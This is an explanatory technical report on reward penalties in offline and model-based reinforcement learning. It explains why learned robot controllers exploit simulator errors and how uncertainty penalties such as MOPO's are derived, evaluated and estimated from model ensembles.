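# Reward penalties that keep learned policies away from regions where the simulator is unreliable

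## Why policies exploit simulator errors

Engineers often train the controller of a robot or vehicle in a simulator before using it on the real machine. Training favours whatever behaviour scores well in the simulator, including behaviour that scores well only because the simulator is wrong. One remedy from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, is to lower the score wherever the simulator is unreliable. This gives the controller a reason to avoid those regions, but it can still enter them if the reward is large enough.

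At each step, the controlled system is in some *state*. For a walking robot, the state might consist of its joint angles and speeds, and the height and tilt of its body. The controller picks an *action*, such as a set of motor commands. The system then moves to a new state and yields a *reward*, a number that measures how well the step went, such as distance covered minus energy used. The rule that picks an action in each state is the *policy*, which is usually a neural network. In the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) formalize this as a Markov decision process, consisting of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution of starting states, a probability T(s′|s,a) of landing in state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function r(s,a) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

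The discount factor matters because training does not aim at the next reward alone. It aims at the *return*, the discounted sum of rewards along a whole trajectory:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Early rewards therefore count for more than late ones. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a single reward of 1 for reaching a goal. With γ = 0.99, that reward is worth 0.86 if the goal is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. Since both the policy and the system may behave randomly, the aim is to maximise the expected return.

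Finding a good policy takes a lot of trial and error, which is slow and sometimes dangerous on real hardware. Policies are therefore trained in a *simulator*, which is any model that produces the next state in place of the real system. The policy acts, the simulator predicts the resulting state, the policy acts on that prediction, and the cycle repeats. A run of the simulator on its own predictions is a *rollout*, and the number of steps in it is the *horizon*. A training algorithm generates rollouts, often millions, and adjusts the policy towards behaviour that produced a high return.

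### Two kinds of simulator and their errors

A physics engine solves hand-written equations of motion for bodies and joints whose masses and shapes its users supply. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2026), a survey of the differences between simulated and real robots, describes several sources of error in these engines. Some physics is missing. Most engines treat robot links as perfectly rigid, although real ones bend and vibrate. Few model the battery, so a simulated motor keeps its full torque in a fast manoeuvre where a real battery's voltage would sag. Contact is especially prone to error because engines approximate sticking, slipping and deformation with simplified formulas that can produce forces with no physical counterpart. Other errors come from wrong parameters, such as an incorrect friction coefficient in an otherwise adequate formula. Engines also advance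 time in finite steps, each of which adds a small integration error.

A *learned dynamics model* contains no hand-written mechanics. It is a network that engineers train on recorded transitions to predict the next state from the current state and action. Its main weakness is sparse data. Where the recordings are dense, the network has plenty to interpolate between, and where they are thin it extrapolates, with nothing to check the result. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling*, put the difficulty in terms of identification: a limited dataset does not single out one dynamics model. Several models can fit the recordings about equally well and still disagree about everything else. (The two kinds of simulator also mix. Aljalbout and colleagues describe "residual" models, in which a network learns to correct the output of a physics engine.)

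Errors of either kind can compound over a rollout, because each prediction becomes the input to the next. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) warns that a model that is accurate one step ahead may still accumulate error over a long plan. If a simulator misjudges a robot's tilt once, by a tenth of a degree, and the robot is unstable enough for any deviation to grow by 5% per step, the error is a little over one degree after 50 steps. After 100 steps it is 13 degrees, which may be the difference between walking and falling. With a learned model, a rollout that has drifted off course may also reach states that the data never covered, where even the one-step predictions are poor.

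A simulator with errors can still be useful. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the *reality gap*, the mismatch between simulated and real dynamics, from the *performance gap*, the difference between a given policy's return in simulation and its return in reality. Every simulator has a reality gap. The performance gap depends on the policy, and it may be almost zero even in a crude simulator if the policy keeps to situations that the simulator models well. Policies do not move through situations at random, so the errors they encounter need not be close to the simulator's average error.

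### Why optimisation finds the errors

Policies exploit simulator errors partly because choosing the action with the highest estimated value favors actions whose values are overestimated, even when each estimate is unbiased. Suppose 100 actions all have a true value of 0, and each value is estimated with an independent error drawn from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). A formula in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives an expected value of about 2.5 for the highest estimate. The action with that estimate therefore looks, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations better than it is.

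Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave the effect a name in the setting of business decisions. Their figures, which Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, show an expected disappointment of 0.85 standard deviations with three equal options and 1.54 with ten. Ben-Haim also gives a proof short enough to repeat. Call the option with the highest estimate the winner, and call the option with the highest true value the best. The winner's true value cannot exceed the best option's true value, and the winner's estimate cannot fall below the best option's estimate. So

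(winner's estimate − winner's true value) ≥ (best option's estimate − best option's true value).

The right-hand side averages zero because the estimates are unbiased and the noise does not affect which option is truly best. The left-hand side, the disappointment, therefore averages zero or more.

The expected disappointment, which is the average amount by which the chosen option's estimated value exceeds its true value, depends on how far apart the options' true values are. If one option is far better than the rest, noise rarely changes the choice. Smith and Winkler (2007) reported in a correction to their own paper that this protection is weaker than they had first printed. With three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22, and it falls to 0.07 only when they lie three standard deviations apart. Policy training seems to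 be an unfavourable case, since much of it consists of choosing between variants of a policy that differ only slightly in true value.

Simulator errors would be a fairly mild problem if they were pure noise of equal size everywhere, because the expected maximum of such noise grows very slowly with the number of options. If the noise is normally distributed, the highest of ten billion draws is expected to be only about 6.4 standard deviations above the mean. Actual simulator errors are worse for two reasons, both of which affect the choice of remedy.

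The simulator's errors also vary in size. In the example, all true values are still 0, but now 90 of the 100 actions have errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, because the simulator models them accurately, and the other ten have errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate among the 90 will be about 0.25, and the highest among the ten will be about 1.5. The action with the highest estimate overall will be one of the ten about 99 times in 100, although they are only a tenth of the actions. Maximisation therefore picks overestimates and also favours the actions for which the simulator is least reliable.

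The other reason is that simulator errors are often systematic, and more careful statistics does not remove them. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) studied this problem for one-off decisions, where an analyst fits a model to past data, uses it to choose a new decision rule, and then uses a model to estimate the gain. They built a synthetic version of the real task of assigning refugees to cities, in which no rule could raise employment above what random assignment achieves. The standard method still reported gains of around 60%, within the 22–75% range that published studies of the real task had reported.

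What makes the result relevant to simulators is the list of precautions that failed to help. The model can be accurate on held-out data, stable and well calibrated, the past assignments can be random, and the analyst can use separate data for choosing the rule and for judging it. Bastani and colleagues show that large spurious gains remain possible under all of these together. Part of their explanation is regularisation, the standard practice of holding a model's estimates back from extremes so that it does not fit noise. Regularisation pulls estimates towards zero where data are few. On the historical data the resulting bias is small, but a new decision rule shifts the distribution of cases, and there the bias can become large. (For a robot, one can add, an estimate near zero is wildly optimistic if the truth is a crash.)

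The experiment shows that a large predicted gain can be entirely false, but not that the published gains were false. Bastani and colleagues report that one of the teams they criticised has since estimated its gains without relying on a model. The experiment also has no rollouts, so it leaves out compounding error, which presumably makes the problem worse.

In reinforcement learning, the same phenomenon is called *model exploitation*. A policy scores well in the simulator by using its errors, and scores badly in reality. *How to Train Your Robot* describes the optimisation as finding the parts of the state space where the model is "erroneously optimistic". Any procedure that climbs towards higher predicted return will do that, even without any intent to exploit errors. This also happens in physics engines. Aljalbout and colleagues note that policies can perform very well in simulation "simply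 by abusing modeling inaccuracies and simulator-specific corner cases".

### Three routes

Suppose a robot can reach its goal by three routes, and the simulator models only two of them accurately.

| Route | Simulated return | True return | Simulator's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 2 | +8 |
| C | 8 | 8 | 0 |

A policy that maximises simulated return takes route B, which has a simulated return of 10 but a true return of 2, the lowest of the three routes. Route C has a true return of 8.

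Overestimates do more harm than underestimates because they attract the policy to places where the simulator is wrong. If the simulator had undervalued B by the same amount, at −6, the policy would have taken C and no harm would have followed. Underestimates do some harm when they fall on the best option. If the simulator undervalued C, the robot might never try it, but it would then settle for a route whose value the simulator estimates correctly.

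Better optimisation does not help either. A search that happened to try only A and C would settle on C and do well, while a thorough search would find B. An ordinary accuracy test might not reveal the error, because the simulator would score perfectly if the test data came only from trips along A and C.

### When nothing corrects the simulator

If the robot can try route B in the real world, the mistake is temporary. It collects 2 instead of 10, the engineers add the trip to the data or adjust the engine, and the next round of training values B correctly. *How to Train Your Robot* recommends alternating data collection and model learning in this way to counter exploitation. The loop works because exploitation sends the robot to the places where the simulator most needs correcting. However, a failed trip has to be acceptable, and another route, D, may have the same defect.

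*Offline reinforcement learning*, as Levine and colleagues define it, trains a policy on previously collected data with no further interaction. An earlier controller or a human operator generated the data, and the policy meets the real system only after training. This is useful for tasks such as driving or medical treatment, where experiments by a half-trained policy would be dangerous. But no new data arrives to correct a simulator fitted to such a dataset, so every further round of optimisation can exploit the same errors. *MOPO* (2020), which introduced one of the best-known penalty methods, says exploitation is a special concern offline for this reason. A policy trained entirely in a physics engine is in much the same position until someone puts it on a robot. Exploitation can also do damage before deployment, and according to *Domain Generalization for Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement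 Learning* (2022), in extreme cases it destabilises training so badly that no usable policy comes out.

Exploitation is not inevitable, however. *Dream-MPC* (2026), which presents a method that plans with a learned model, compared predicted and actual returns on a task in which a two-link pendulum must swing itself upright. The differences were small over three training runs with ten test episodes each. The paper attributes this to the method predicting only a short way ahead and making a new plan at every step, so its predictions are constantly corrected by what actually happens. This result covers one task, and the paper acknowledges that its models of other tasks may be less accurate. Still, the result suggests that the danger grows with how far ahead a policy relies on unchecked predictions.

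Engineers can respond in four broad ways. They can improve the simulator by measuring its parameters more carefully, learning a correction to it or collecting data where it is poor, though Aljalbout and colleagues regard perfect fidelity as out of reach. They can train one policy across many simulators with varied physical parameters (*domain randomisation*), so that exploiting a quirk of one simulator earns little in the others. They can restrict the policy, for instance by keeping it close to the behaviour that produced the data, which *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) describes as a simple way to prevent exploitation. Or they can leave the policy unrestricted and penalise the reward wherever the simulator is unreliable. Too much caution can reduce the return under any of these approaches. For example, a rule strict enough to exclude both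 B and C would leave the robot on route A, with a return of 6 where 8 was available. Lin and colleagues make this complaint about existing offline methods, which in their view are so pessimistic in pursuit of robustness that the policy generalises poorly. *MOPO* weighs the possible gain from leaving the familiar data against the risk of relying on the simulator's errors there, and a penalty accounts for that risk by lowering the reward.

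## From model error to a reward penalty

A penalty is large enough if a policy's penalised return in the simulator never exceeds its true return. Any policy that scores well after the penalty then does at least as well in reality. *MOPO* derives a penalty with this property. The derivation starts from the simulator's error at a single step, works out how such errors affect the whole return, and then replaces the unknown quantities with upper bounds.

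### From one-step errors to the return

Let T stand for the real system's transition probabilities, as before, and T̂ for the simulator's. Let η(π) be the true expected return of a policy π, and η̂(π) its expected return in the simulator. The real system and the simulator have the same reward function, so any difference between the two returns comes from the transitions.

The *value* V(s) of a state is the expected return from that state onwards when π acts in the real system. If the policy takes action a in state s, the simulator and the real system may lead to different next states. The one-step error is the difference in what those states are worth:

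G(s,a) = (average V of the simulator's next state) − (average V of the real next state)

Suppose the simulator predicts that a robot's foot will hold, which leads to a state worth 50. In reality the foot slips one time in ten, and a slip leads to a state worth 20. The real average value is 47, so G is 50 − 47 = 3.

The *telescoping lemma*, which *MOPO* adapts from earlier work, connects these one-step errors to the return:

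η̂(π) − η(π) = γ · E[G(s₀,a₀) + γG(s₁,a₁) + γ²G(s₂,a₂) + …]

The states and actions on the right come from rollouts of π in the simulator. To prove the lemma, let Wⱼ be the expected return of a hybrid trajectory whose first j transitions come from the simulator and the rest from the real system. W₀ is the true return, and Wⱼ approaches the simulated return as j grows. Wⱼ and Wⱼ₊₁ differ in a single transition, which changes the return by γʲ⁺¹ times the expected one-step error at that point. When we add up these differences, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the simulated return minus the true return.

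The lemma is exact, so it covers compounding error. If a rollout drifts into states that the simulator models badly, the errors at those states are included in the sum. The sum is over states that the policy visits in the simulator, so a training algorithm could compute it during rollouts, without using the real system, if it knew G.

### Replacing the unknown error with a bound

G depends on the policy's true value function, which is unknown. *MOPO* therefore asks how large G could be for any value function that is possible at all. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, every value lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ), and

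|G(s,a)| ≤ d(s,a) / (1−γ)

where d(s,a) is the *total variation distance* between T̂ and T at that state and action. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the simulator and the real system give to any set of next states. It is 0 if they agree completely and 1 if they have no outcome in common. In the slipping example, d is 0.1. With γ = 0.99 the bound on G is 10, about three times the actual error.

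(The convention matters by a factor of two. *MOPO* also allows negative rewards, and it treats the distance above as equal to another one that is in fact twice as large. With rewards between 0 and 1 and the distance as given here, the constant 1/(1−γ) is correct.)

Many physics engines are deterministic. If the real system is too, the total variation distance is 1 whenever the predicted next state is wrong at all, so a knee angle that is off by a thousandth of a degree counts as much as a robot launched into the air. As an alternative, *MOPO* offers the *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how far one would have to move the simulator's predictions to match reality. For two deterministic systems, it is the distance between the predicted and actual next states. But using it requires a limit on how fast the value can change from one state to a neighbouring one, and according to *MOPO* this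 is generally impossible to verify. That limit may also be very large for a robot on the edge of falling over. *MOPO* prefers total variation because it requires bounded rewards, which is a much milder assumption.

What remains unknown is d itself. Suppose that we have an uncertainty estimate u(s,a) that is at least as large as d(s,a) for every state and action. Write c for 1/(1−γ), and set the penalty weight to λ = γc. Then

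η(π) ≥ E[Σ γᵗ (r(sₜ,aₜ) − λu(sₜ,aₜ))]

with the expectation again over rollouts in the simulator. The right-hand side is the return that π earns in the simulator on the penalised reward r − λu. It is a lower bound on the true return, and the bound holds for every policy. This matters because training searches through a great many policies and would tend to find the exceptions.

The three routes from the previous section illustrate the bound. The penalties here are invented, but each is at least as large as the simulator's error on its route.

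| Route | Simulated return | Total penalty | Penalised return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 6 |
| B | 10 | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 8 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 8 |

After training on the penalised return, the robot now takes C, the best route. The penalties did not have to be accurate for this. C has a penalty of 1.5 even though the simulator makes no error there. If that penalty were 3, the robot would take A and earn 6 instead of 8, a modest loss. But if the penalty on B were only 2, B's penalised return would be 8, again the highest, and the robot would take B and earn 2.

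### The guarantee and its size

A lower bound alone does not show that the resulting policy is any good, since a penalty of a million per step would also give a lower bound. The main theorem of *MOPO* covers this. Let π̂ be the policy with the highest penalised return, and let ε_u(π) be the expected discounted sum of u along rollouts of π in the simulator. Then

η(π̂) ≥ sup over all π of { η(π) − 2λε_u(π) }

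The true return of the trained policy π̂ is at least that of any other policy π, minus twice the total penalty π would incur. This is because the true return of π̂ is at least its penalised return, which is at least the penalised return of π, since π̂ has the highest penalised return. The penalised return of π is its simulated return minus λε_u(π). Its simulated return is at most λε_u(π) below its true return, because the bound on the simulator's error works in both directions. The penalty therefore counts twice, because we subtract it once and the simulator may also underestimate the return of π by up to the same amount.

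The theorem holds for all comparison policies at once, so we can choose any of them, and we don't have to decide in advance how far the trained policy may stray from the data. If we choose the policy that generated the data, u should be small along its path, so the trained policy should do about as well or better. If we choose the best possible policy, the loss depends on how well the simulator models the states that policy visits.

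Suppose rewards are at most 1 and γ = 0.99. Then c is 100 and λ is 99. If the distance between the simulator and reality is 0.01, the penalty is 0.99 per step, almost as large as the maximum reward. If u is 0.01 everywhere, its discounted sum is 0.01 × 100 = 1, and the allowed loss is 2 × 99 × 1 = 198. The largest possible return is only 100, so the guarantee is useless. At u = 0.0001 the allowed loss is 1.98, which is useful, but the simulator's probabilities must never be off by more than 0.0001.

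The guarantee weakens over long horizons because the allowed loss, which is 2γu/(1−γ)² when u is constant, grows with the square of 1/(1−γ), roughly the number of steps that matter to the return. With γ = 0.9 and u = 0.01, the allowed loss is 1.8 out of a possible 10, so the same simulator that had no useful guarantee over a hundred steps has a reasonable one over ten.

The penalty can still be useful when the guarantee is empty. If u is the same everywhere and rollouts cannot end early, the penalty lowers every policy's return by the same amount, so it doesn't change which policy is best. Only differences in u affect behaviour. A penalty could therefore steer a policy well even if its absolute level is far from what the theorem requires, provided that u is larger where the simulator is worse.

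The assumption that u bounds the true error at every state and action is harder to defend, because it has to hold even where there are no data to check it against. *MOPO* calls the source of such a u an "oracle". The selection effect from the previous section also applies to the penalised reward, so a policy that maximises r − λu will tend to find the states where u is too small.

### Why uncertainty elsewhere does little harm

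In a system with many states, u will be large almost everywhere, because no dataset covers more than a small part of what a robot could do. The method can still learn a useful policy, because the loss term in the guarantee contains only the uncertainty along the path of the comparison policy. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) made this argument in a general form in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* They study *pessimism*, which means valuing a policy by a deliberately low estimate of its return where knowledge is poor.

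They split the gap between a trained policy and the best policy into three parts. The first is optimisation error, which disappears if the policy always takes the action with the highest estimated value. The second, which they call intrinsic uncertainty, is the estimation error along the best policy's path. The third, *spurious correlation*, is the estimation error along the trained policy's path. The optimizer's curse from the previous section makes this third part the troublesome one. The errors influenced which path training chose, so even unbiased errors do not average out to zero along it.

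They illustrate this with a choice between actions that the data cover unevenly. The estimate for an action with N recorded trials has a variance of 1/N. The hundred actions in the previous section were similar, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for 90 of them and 1 for the other ten. If we subtract three standard deviations from each estimate, the highest score among the 90 falls from about 0.25 to about −0.05, and the highest among the ten falls from about 1.5 to about −1.5. We now choose one of the accurately modelled actions, and its score is slightly below the true value of 0 instead of well above it.

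For decisions over many steps, Jin and colleagues use an algorithm called pessimistic value iteration. It starts at the last step and works backwards. At each step it

- estimates from the data the value of every action, which is the immediate reward plus the estimated value of the next state;
- subtracts an uncertainty term Γ(s,a);
- clips the result so that it stays between zero and the largest return still possible;
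- and chooses the action with the highest remaining value.

Subtracting Γ from an action's value has the same effect as subtracting it from the reward at that step, so this is a reward penalty too. Γ must exceed the error of the estimate at every state, action and step simultaneously, with high probability. The loss of the resulting policy is then at most twice the sum of Γ along the path of the best policy.

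The bound resembles the one in *MOPO*, with two differences. First, Jin and colleagues measure uncertainty along the path that the best policy takes in the real system, while *MOPO* measures it along a path in the simulator. Second, Γ bounds the error in the estimated value directly, whereas *MOPO* bounds the error in the transition probabilities and multiplies it by the largest value any state could have, which is part of why its numbers are so large.

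For systems with few enough states to count visits, *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) sets the uncertainty penalty to a constant divided by √n, where n is the number of times the data contain a given action in a given state. An action with 100 recorded trials gets a tenth of the penalty of an action with one trial or none. The constant grows with the number of steps in the task and, slowly, with the number of states and actions.

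Jin and colleagues work out what this implies for a deterministic system, where the bound on the loss depends only on how often the data contain the state–action pairs on the best policy's path. The algorithm is not given that path, but its loss is of the same order as if it were. Because other pairs do not affect the bound, the trained policy can also outperform the policy that recorded the data. If an operator spent most of the time on poor manoeuvres and some on good ones, the poor ones do not make the trained policy worse.

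The uncertainty along the best path remains. For systems whose transitions and rewards are linear in known features, Jin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case than pessimistic value iteration, apart from factors that depend on the number of features and steps. If the data cover the best path, the loss shrinks as the inverse square root of the number of recorded trajectories, so halving it takes four times the data. No algorithm can recover the missing information if the data don't cover that path, but one can still compare the learned policy with the best policy the data do cover, as the guarantee in *MOPO* does.

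When a policy can try actions in the real system, algorithms often add a bonus for uncertain actions so that the policy explores them. Pessimistic value iteration subtracts that bonus as a penalty instead, because offline learning has no new trials to correct an overestimate.

### A penalty as a soft worst case

A penalty can also be derived from a *robust* decision problem, without starting from error bounds. A limited dataset leaves many models of the system plausible, so a cautious engineer might judge each policy by its return under the plausible model that is worst for it, and choose the policy that scores highest. The difficulty is deciding which set of models to consider. If the set is too small, it may exclude the true model, and if it is too large, the engineer ends up preparing for absurd possibilities.

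Zhang, Hu and Li (2023) study a softer version in *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs*. The adversary may pick any model but incurs a penalty for departing from the nominal one, which is the model the engineer considers most likely. The penalty is added to the policy's reward, so the adversary departs only where the damage to the policy outweighs the penalty. The hard version is a special case in which the penalty is zero inside a fixed set of models and infinite outside it. Zhang, Hu and Li recommend the soft version for cases where nobody can specify the set explicitly.

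Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, use this framework to explain reward penalties, although their own method does without them. They set the charge to α times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The adversary's best choice at a single step then has a closed form. If V is the value of the next state, the policy should value the step at

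−α log E[exp(−V/α)] ≈ E[V] − Var(V)/(2α)

where the mean and variance are those under the nominal model. The approximation is good when α is large. The first term is the ordinary expected value, and the second is a penalty that grows with the spread of possible outcomes. A small α makes the adversary's changes cheap and the penalty large, so 1/α plays the part of the penalty weight λ.

Suppose the next state is worth 100 or 80 with equal probability, so the mean is 90 and the variance is 100. At α = 50, the adversary raises the probability of the bad outcome from 50% to about 60%. The approximate penalty is 100/(2 × 50) = 1, and the exact one is 0.99. At α = 5, the approximate penalty is 10, but the exact one is only 6.6. As α falls towards zero, the exact penalty approaches 10, which is equivalent to treating the bad outcome as certain. So λ sets the strength of the adversary the policy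 is optimized against, from no adversary to the worst case.

Zhang and colleagues prove that this kind of problem is equivalent to one with no adversary and a risk-averse policy, meaning one that avoids variation in its outcomes. This exposes a weakness in using the argument to justify penalising ignorance. In the derivation of Ni and colleagues, the variance comes from the true dynamics, so it measures *aleatoric* uncertainty, the randomness in the system itself. The penalties in this report address *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data.

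Nobody knows the true dynamics, so engineers use an *ensemble*, several models of the same system. The variance across an ensemble includes both the randomness that each model predicts and the disagreement between models, so Ni and colleagues call it a practical surrogate for the penalty. The formula also contains the variance of the next state's *value*, whereas many penalties use the spread of the predicted state, even when that spread doesn't affect the return. The soft worst case therefore helps explain what a penalty does, but it does not establish that any particular u is right.

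The drawback of a penalty is that a policy preparing for the worst will avoid an option that the data do not cover, even if that option is better on average. Ni and colleagues demonstrate this with a choice between two options, only one of which appears in the data. With a large enough λ, the policy always takes the familiar option, however good the other is.

### The algorithm in practice

The practical algorithm in *MOPO* builds on MBPO (model-based policy optimisation), an earlier method that trains a policy on short rollouts in a learned dynamics model. The MOPO algorithm runs as follows.

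1. Train seven neural networks on the recorded transitions, and keep the five that predict 1,000 held-out transitions best. Each network outputs a normal distribution over the next state and reward, with a mean and a spread.
2. Pick a state from the recorded data as the start of a rollout.
3. Let the current policy choose an action. Pick one of the networks at random and draw the next state and the reward from its prediction.
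4. Compute u(s,a) as the largest spread that any of the networks predicts, and subtract λu(s,a) from the reward.
5. Store the transition, and repeat steps 3 and 4 until the rollout reaches its horizon, which was one or five steps on the main benchmark.
6. Update the policy with soft actor-critic, a standard training algorithm, on batches in which 5% of the transitions are recorded and the rest are simulated. Then go back to step 2.

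Step 4 drops the guarantee. The theorem needs a u that is never smaller than the true error, and a spread that a network has learned to predict is no such thing. Where there are no data, nothing has taught the network how large its spread should be. The paper acknowledges that its estimate "lacks theoretical guarantees" and defends it by its results. It also gives up the theoretical λ and tunes the weight for each dataset, mostly to values between 0.5 and 5. (These are not directly comparable with 99, because a predicted spread and a total variation distance have different units.)

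The rollouts also differ from the theory. The derivation concerns complete trajectories from the system's starting states, while the algorithm simulates a few steps from a recorded state and estimates later rewards with a learned value function. These short rollouts keep the policy's simulated experience near the data even without a penalty, so the algorithm's scores reflect both the short rollouts and the penalty.

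### The results from 2020

*MOPO* reports scores on twelve datasets from D4RL, a benchmark of recorded data for offline reinforcement learning. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. The data come from three simulated robots: the two-legged runner halfcheetah, the one-legged hopper and the two-legged walker2d. The "real" system in these tests is a physics engine, and the simulator is a network that learned to imitate it. The random datasets come from an untrained policy and the medium ones from a partly trained policy. The mixed datasets contain all the experience a policy collected during training, and most of the medium-expert ones combine data from a partly trained policy and a fully trained one. Each cell below gives the penalised method's score, followed by the score of MBPO, which has no penalty.

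| Dataset | Halfcheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 35.4 / 30.7 | 11.7 / 4.5 | 13.6 / 8.6 |
| Medium | 42.3 / 28.3 | 28.0 / 4.9 | 17.8 / 12.7 |
| Mixed | 53.1 / 47.3 | 67.5 / 49.8 | 39.0 / 22.2 |
| Medium-expert | 63.3 / 9.7 | 23.7 / 56.0 | 44.6 / 7.6 |

The penalised method scored higher than the unpenalised one on 11 of the 12 datasets, averaging 36.7 against 23.5. Its largest gain was on halfcheetah medium-expert. Some of the other gains are small compared with the variation between the six training runs on each dataset. On walker2d medium, for example, the penalised method scored 17.8 (standard deviation 19.3) and the unpenalised one 12.7 (standard deviation 7.6). Methods without a simulator did better on most of the medium datasets, in one case scoring 81.3 against 17.8. The paper suggests that the actions in these datasets vary too little for a learned model to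 generalise well.

On hopper medium-expert, the exception, plain imitation of the recorded actions scored 111.9 and the penalised method scored 23.7. This is more serious than a single loss suggests, because the theorem implies that the trained policy should do about as well as any policy that stays where the simulator is accurate, and a policy that imitates the data should clearly be one of these. The paper does not explain the result. The guarantee did not carry over to the algorithm, either because the penalty was badly wrong somewhere or because training failed to find the policy with the highest penalised return.

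The case for a penalty is strongest where the policy has to leave the data. In the ant-angle task, the data shows a four-legged robot running straight ahead, but the new reward is for running at an angle of 30 degrees. The penalised method scored 2,531 and MBPO scored 14. The best recorded trajectory scored 2,312 under the new reward, so the policy improved on everything in its data, but only by about 9%. In a second task, halfcheetah had to jump while running, and the scores were 4,017 with the penalty, 2,971 for MBPO and 1,809 for the best recorded trajectory. For both tasks, the paper changed step 3 of the algorithm to draw rollout actions at random, because this worked better.

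The method could go only a limited distance beyond the data. At a required angle of 45 degrees, it scored 2,571, somewhat below the best recorded trajectory's 3,169. At 60 degrees it did no better than the average recorded trajectory, and at 90 degrees its score was negative.

These comparisons with MBPO do not isolate the effect of the penalty, however. The paper describes MBPO as essentially its own method without the penalty, but it also reports results for its own code with the penalty switched off, and these differ from MBPO's. On ant-angle, the method scored 19 without the penalty, a trivial difference from MBPO, so the penalty seems to account for the whole gain there. On the mixed halfcheetah data, the method's undiscounted return was 6,406 with the penalty and 6,409 without it, while MBPO reached only 5,598, so the advantage over MBPO must have come from something else. On the mixed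 walker2d data, the penalty accounted for about half of the advantage.

The same experiment included a version that computed its penalty from the simulator's actual error, which can be measured only because the "real" system is also a program. On the mixed halfcheetah data, where the estimated penalty had made no difference, this version scored 6,984. On the jumping task it scored 3,819, slightly less than the 4,017 with the estimated penalty. A better error estimate can apparently help on some tasks, but even the true error does not always give the best penalty.

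## Estimating where the simulator is unreliable

The guarantee behind the reward penalty holds only if the uncertainty estimate u(s,a) is never smaller than the simulator's error. Nobody can compute such an estimate without knowing the real system, so engineers use substitutes. A good substitute increases in proportion to the simulator's error. It must do so even for the states and actions that training steers the policy toward, which may be very different from the recorded data.

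The estimate u must be roughly proportional to the simulator's error, as well as rank states correctly. Tuning λ can fix an estimate that is ten times too small everywhere, but it can't fix wrong proportions. Suppose the simulator's errors at three states are 0.1, 1 and 10, and u ranks them correctly with values of 1, 2 and 3. For the penalty λu to cover the largest error, λ must be at least 10/3. The state with an error of 0.1 then gets a penalty of at least 3.3, so the policy will avoid a state that the simulator models well.

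An error estimate is *calibrated* when its size matches the size of the actual error. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of safety problems in learned simulators, treats confidence that does not match the frequency or size of the errors as a failure, especially where data are thin, but does not treat uncertainty itself as one. An estimate can rank errors well and still be badly calibrated, as the title of *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), an audit of a legged-robot simulator, suggests.

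An ordinary test on held-out data doesn't check either property where it matters, because the held-out transitions usually come from the same policy as the training data.

### Five estimates from an ensemble

Most methods train an ensemble of networks on the same recordings from different random starting weights. The networks' predictions are free to diverge where data are thin, so the spread between them can serve as a warning. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared the main ways to turn an ensemble into a number. Let network i predict a normal distribution pᵢ with mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ². For a single predicted quantity, the estimates are:

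- **Largest predicted variance:** maxᵢ σᵢ². This is the kind of estimate that *MOPO* uses.
- **Largest pairwise difference:** maxᵢⱼ |μᵢ − μⱼ|.
- **Ensemble standard deviation:** √(average of the σᵢ² + variance of the μᵢ).
- **Log-likelihood variance:** draw a next state s′ from one network, compute log pᵢ(s′) under every network, and take the variance of the results.
- **Leave-one-out divergence:** the Kullback–Leibler divergence from one randomly chosen network's distribution to a normal distribution that summarises all the others.

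Suppose three networks predict how fast a robot's foot will move, in centimetres per second. On gravel, where the foot slides unpredictably, they predict 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1, each with a standard deviation of 1. For a sharp turn that the data hardly cover, they predict 3, 5 and 7, each with a standard deviation of 0.2.

| Estimate | Gravel | Sharp turn |
|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted variance | 1 | 0.04 |
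| Largest pairwise difference | 0.2 | 4 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 1.00 | 1.65 |
| Log-likelihood variance | about 0 | 556 or 7,222 |
| Leave-one-out divergence | about 0 | 1.8 or 5.5 |

The first two estimates rank the situations in opposite orders. The largest predicted variance is 25 times higher on gravel, and the largest pairwise difference is 20 times higher in the turn. The ensemble standard deviation includes both the disagreement between the models' means and the noise they predict. In the turn, disagreement contributes 2.67 of the total variance of 2.71, and predicted noise contributes 0.04. On gravel, almost all of the variance comes from predicted noise. *WIMLE* (2026), a method that gives uncertain simulated transitions less weight in training, uses the same kind of sum and calls the variance of the means epistemic and the average of the variances aleatoric.

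In principle, the penalty should ignore the noise on gravel, because a simulator that predicts the right amount of randomness is not making an error. A penalty based on the largest predicted variance would keep the robot off gravel unnecessarily. But Lu and colleagues note that work in this field had used only deterministic systems. These have no randomness to predict, so a large predicted variance probably reflects a poor fit. That may be why the estimate in *MOPO* works as well as it does.

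The last two estimates have two values in the turn because they depend on chance. The log-likelihood variance is 556 if the drawn speed is the middle network's prediction, and 7,222 if it is either outer network's prediction. It is also very sensitive to the predicted spread. Halving each standard deviation in the turn from 0.2 to 0.1 would make the log-likelihood variance 16 times as large, even though the networks would disagree by the same amount.

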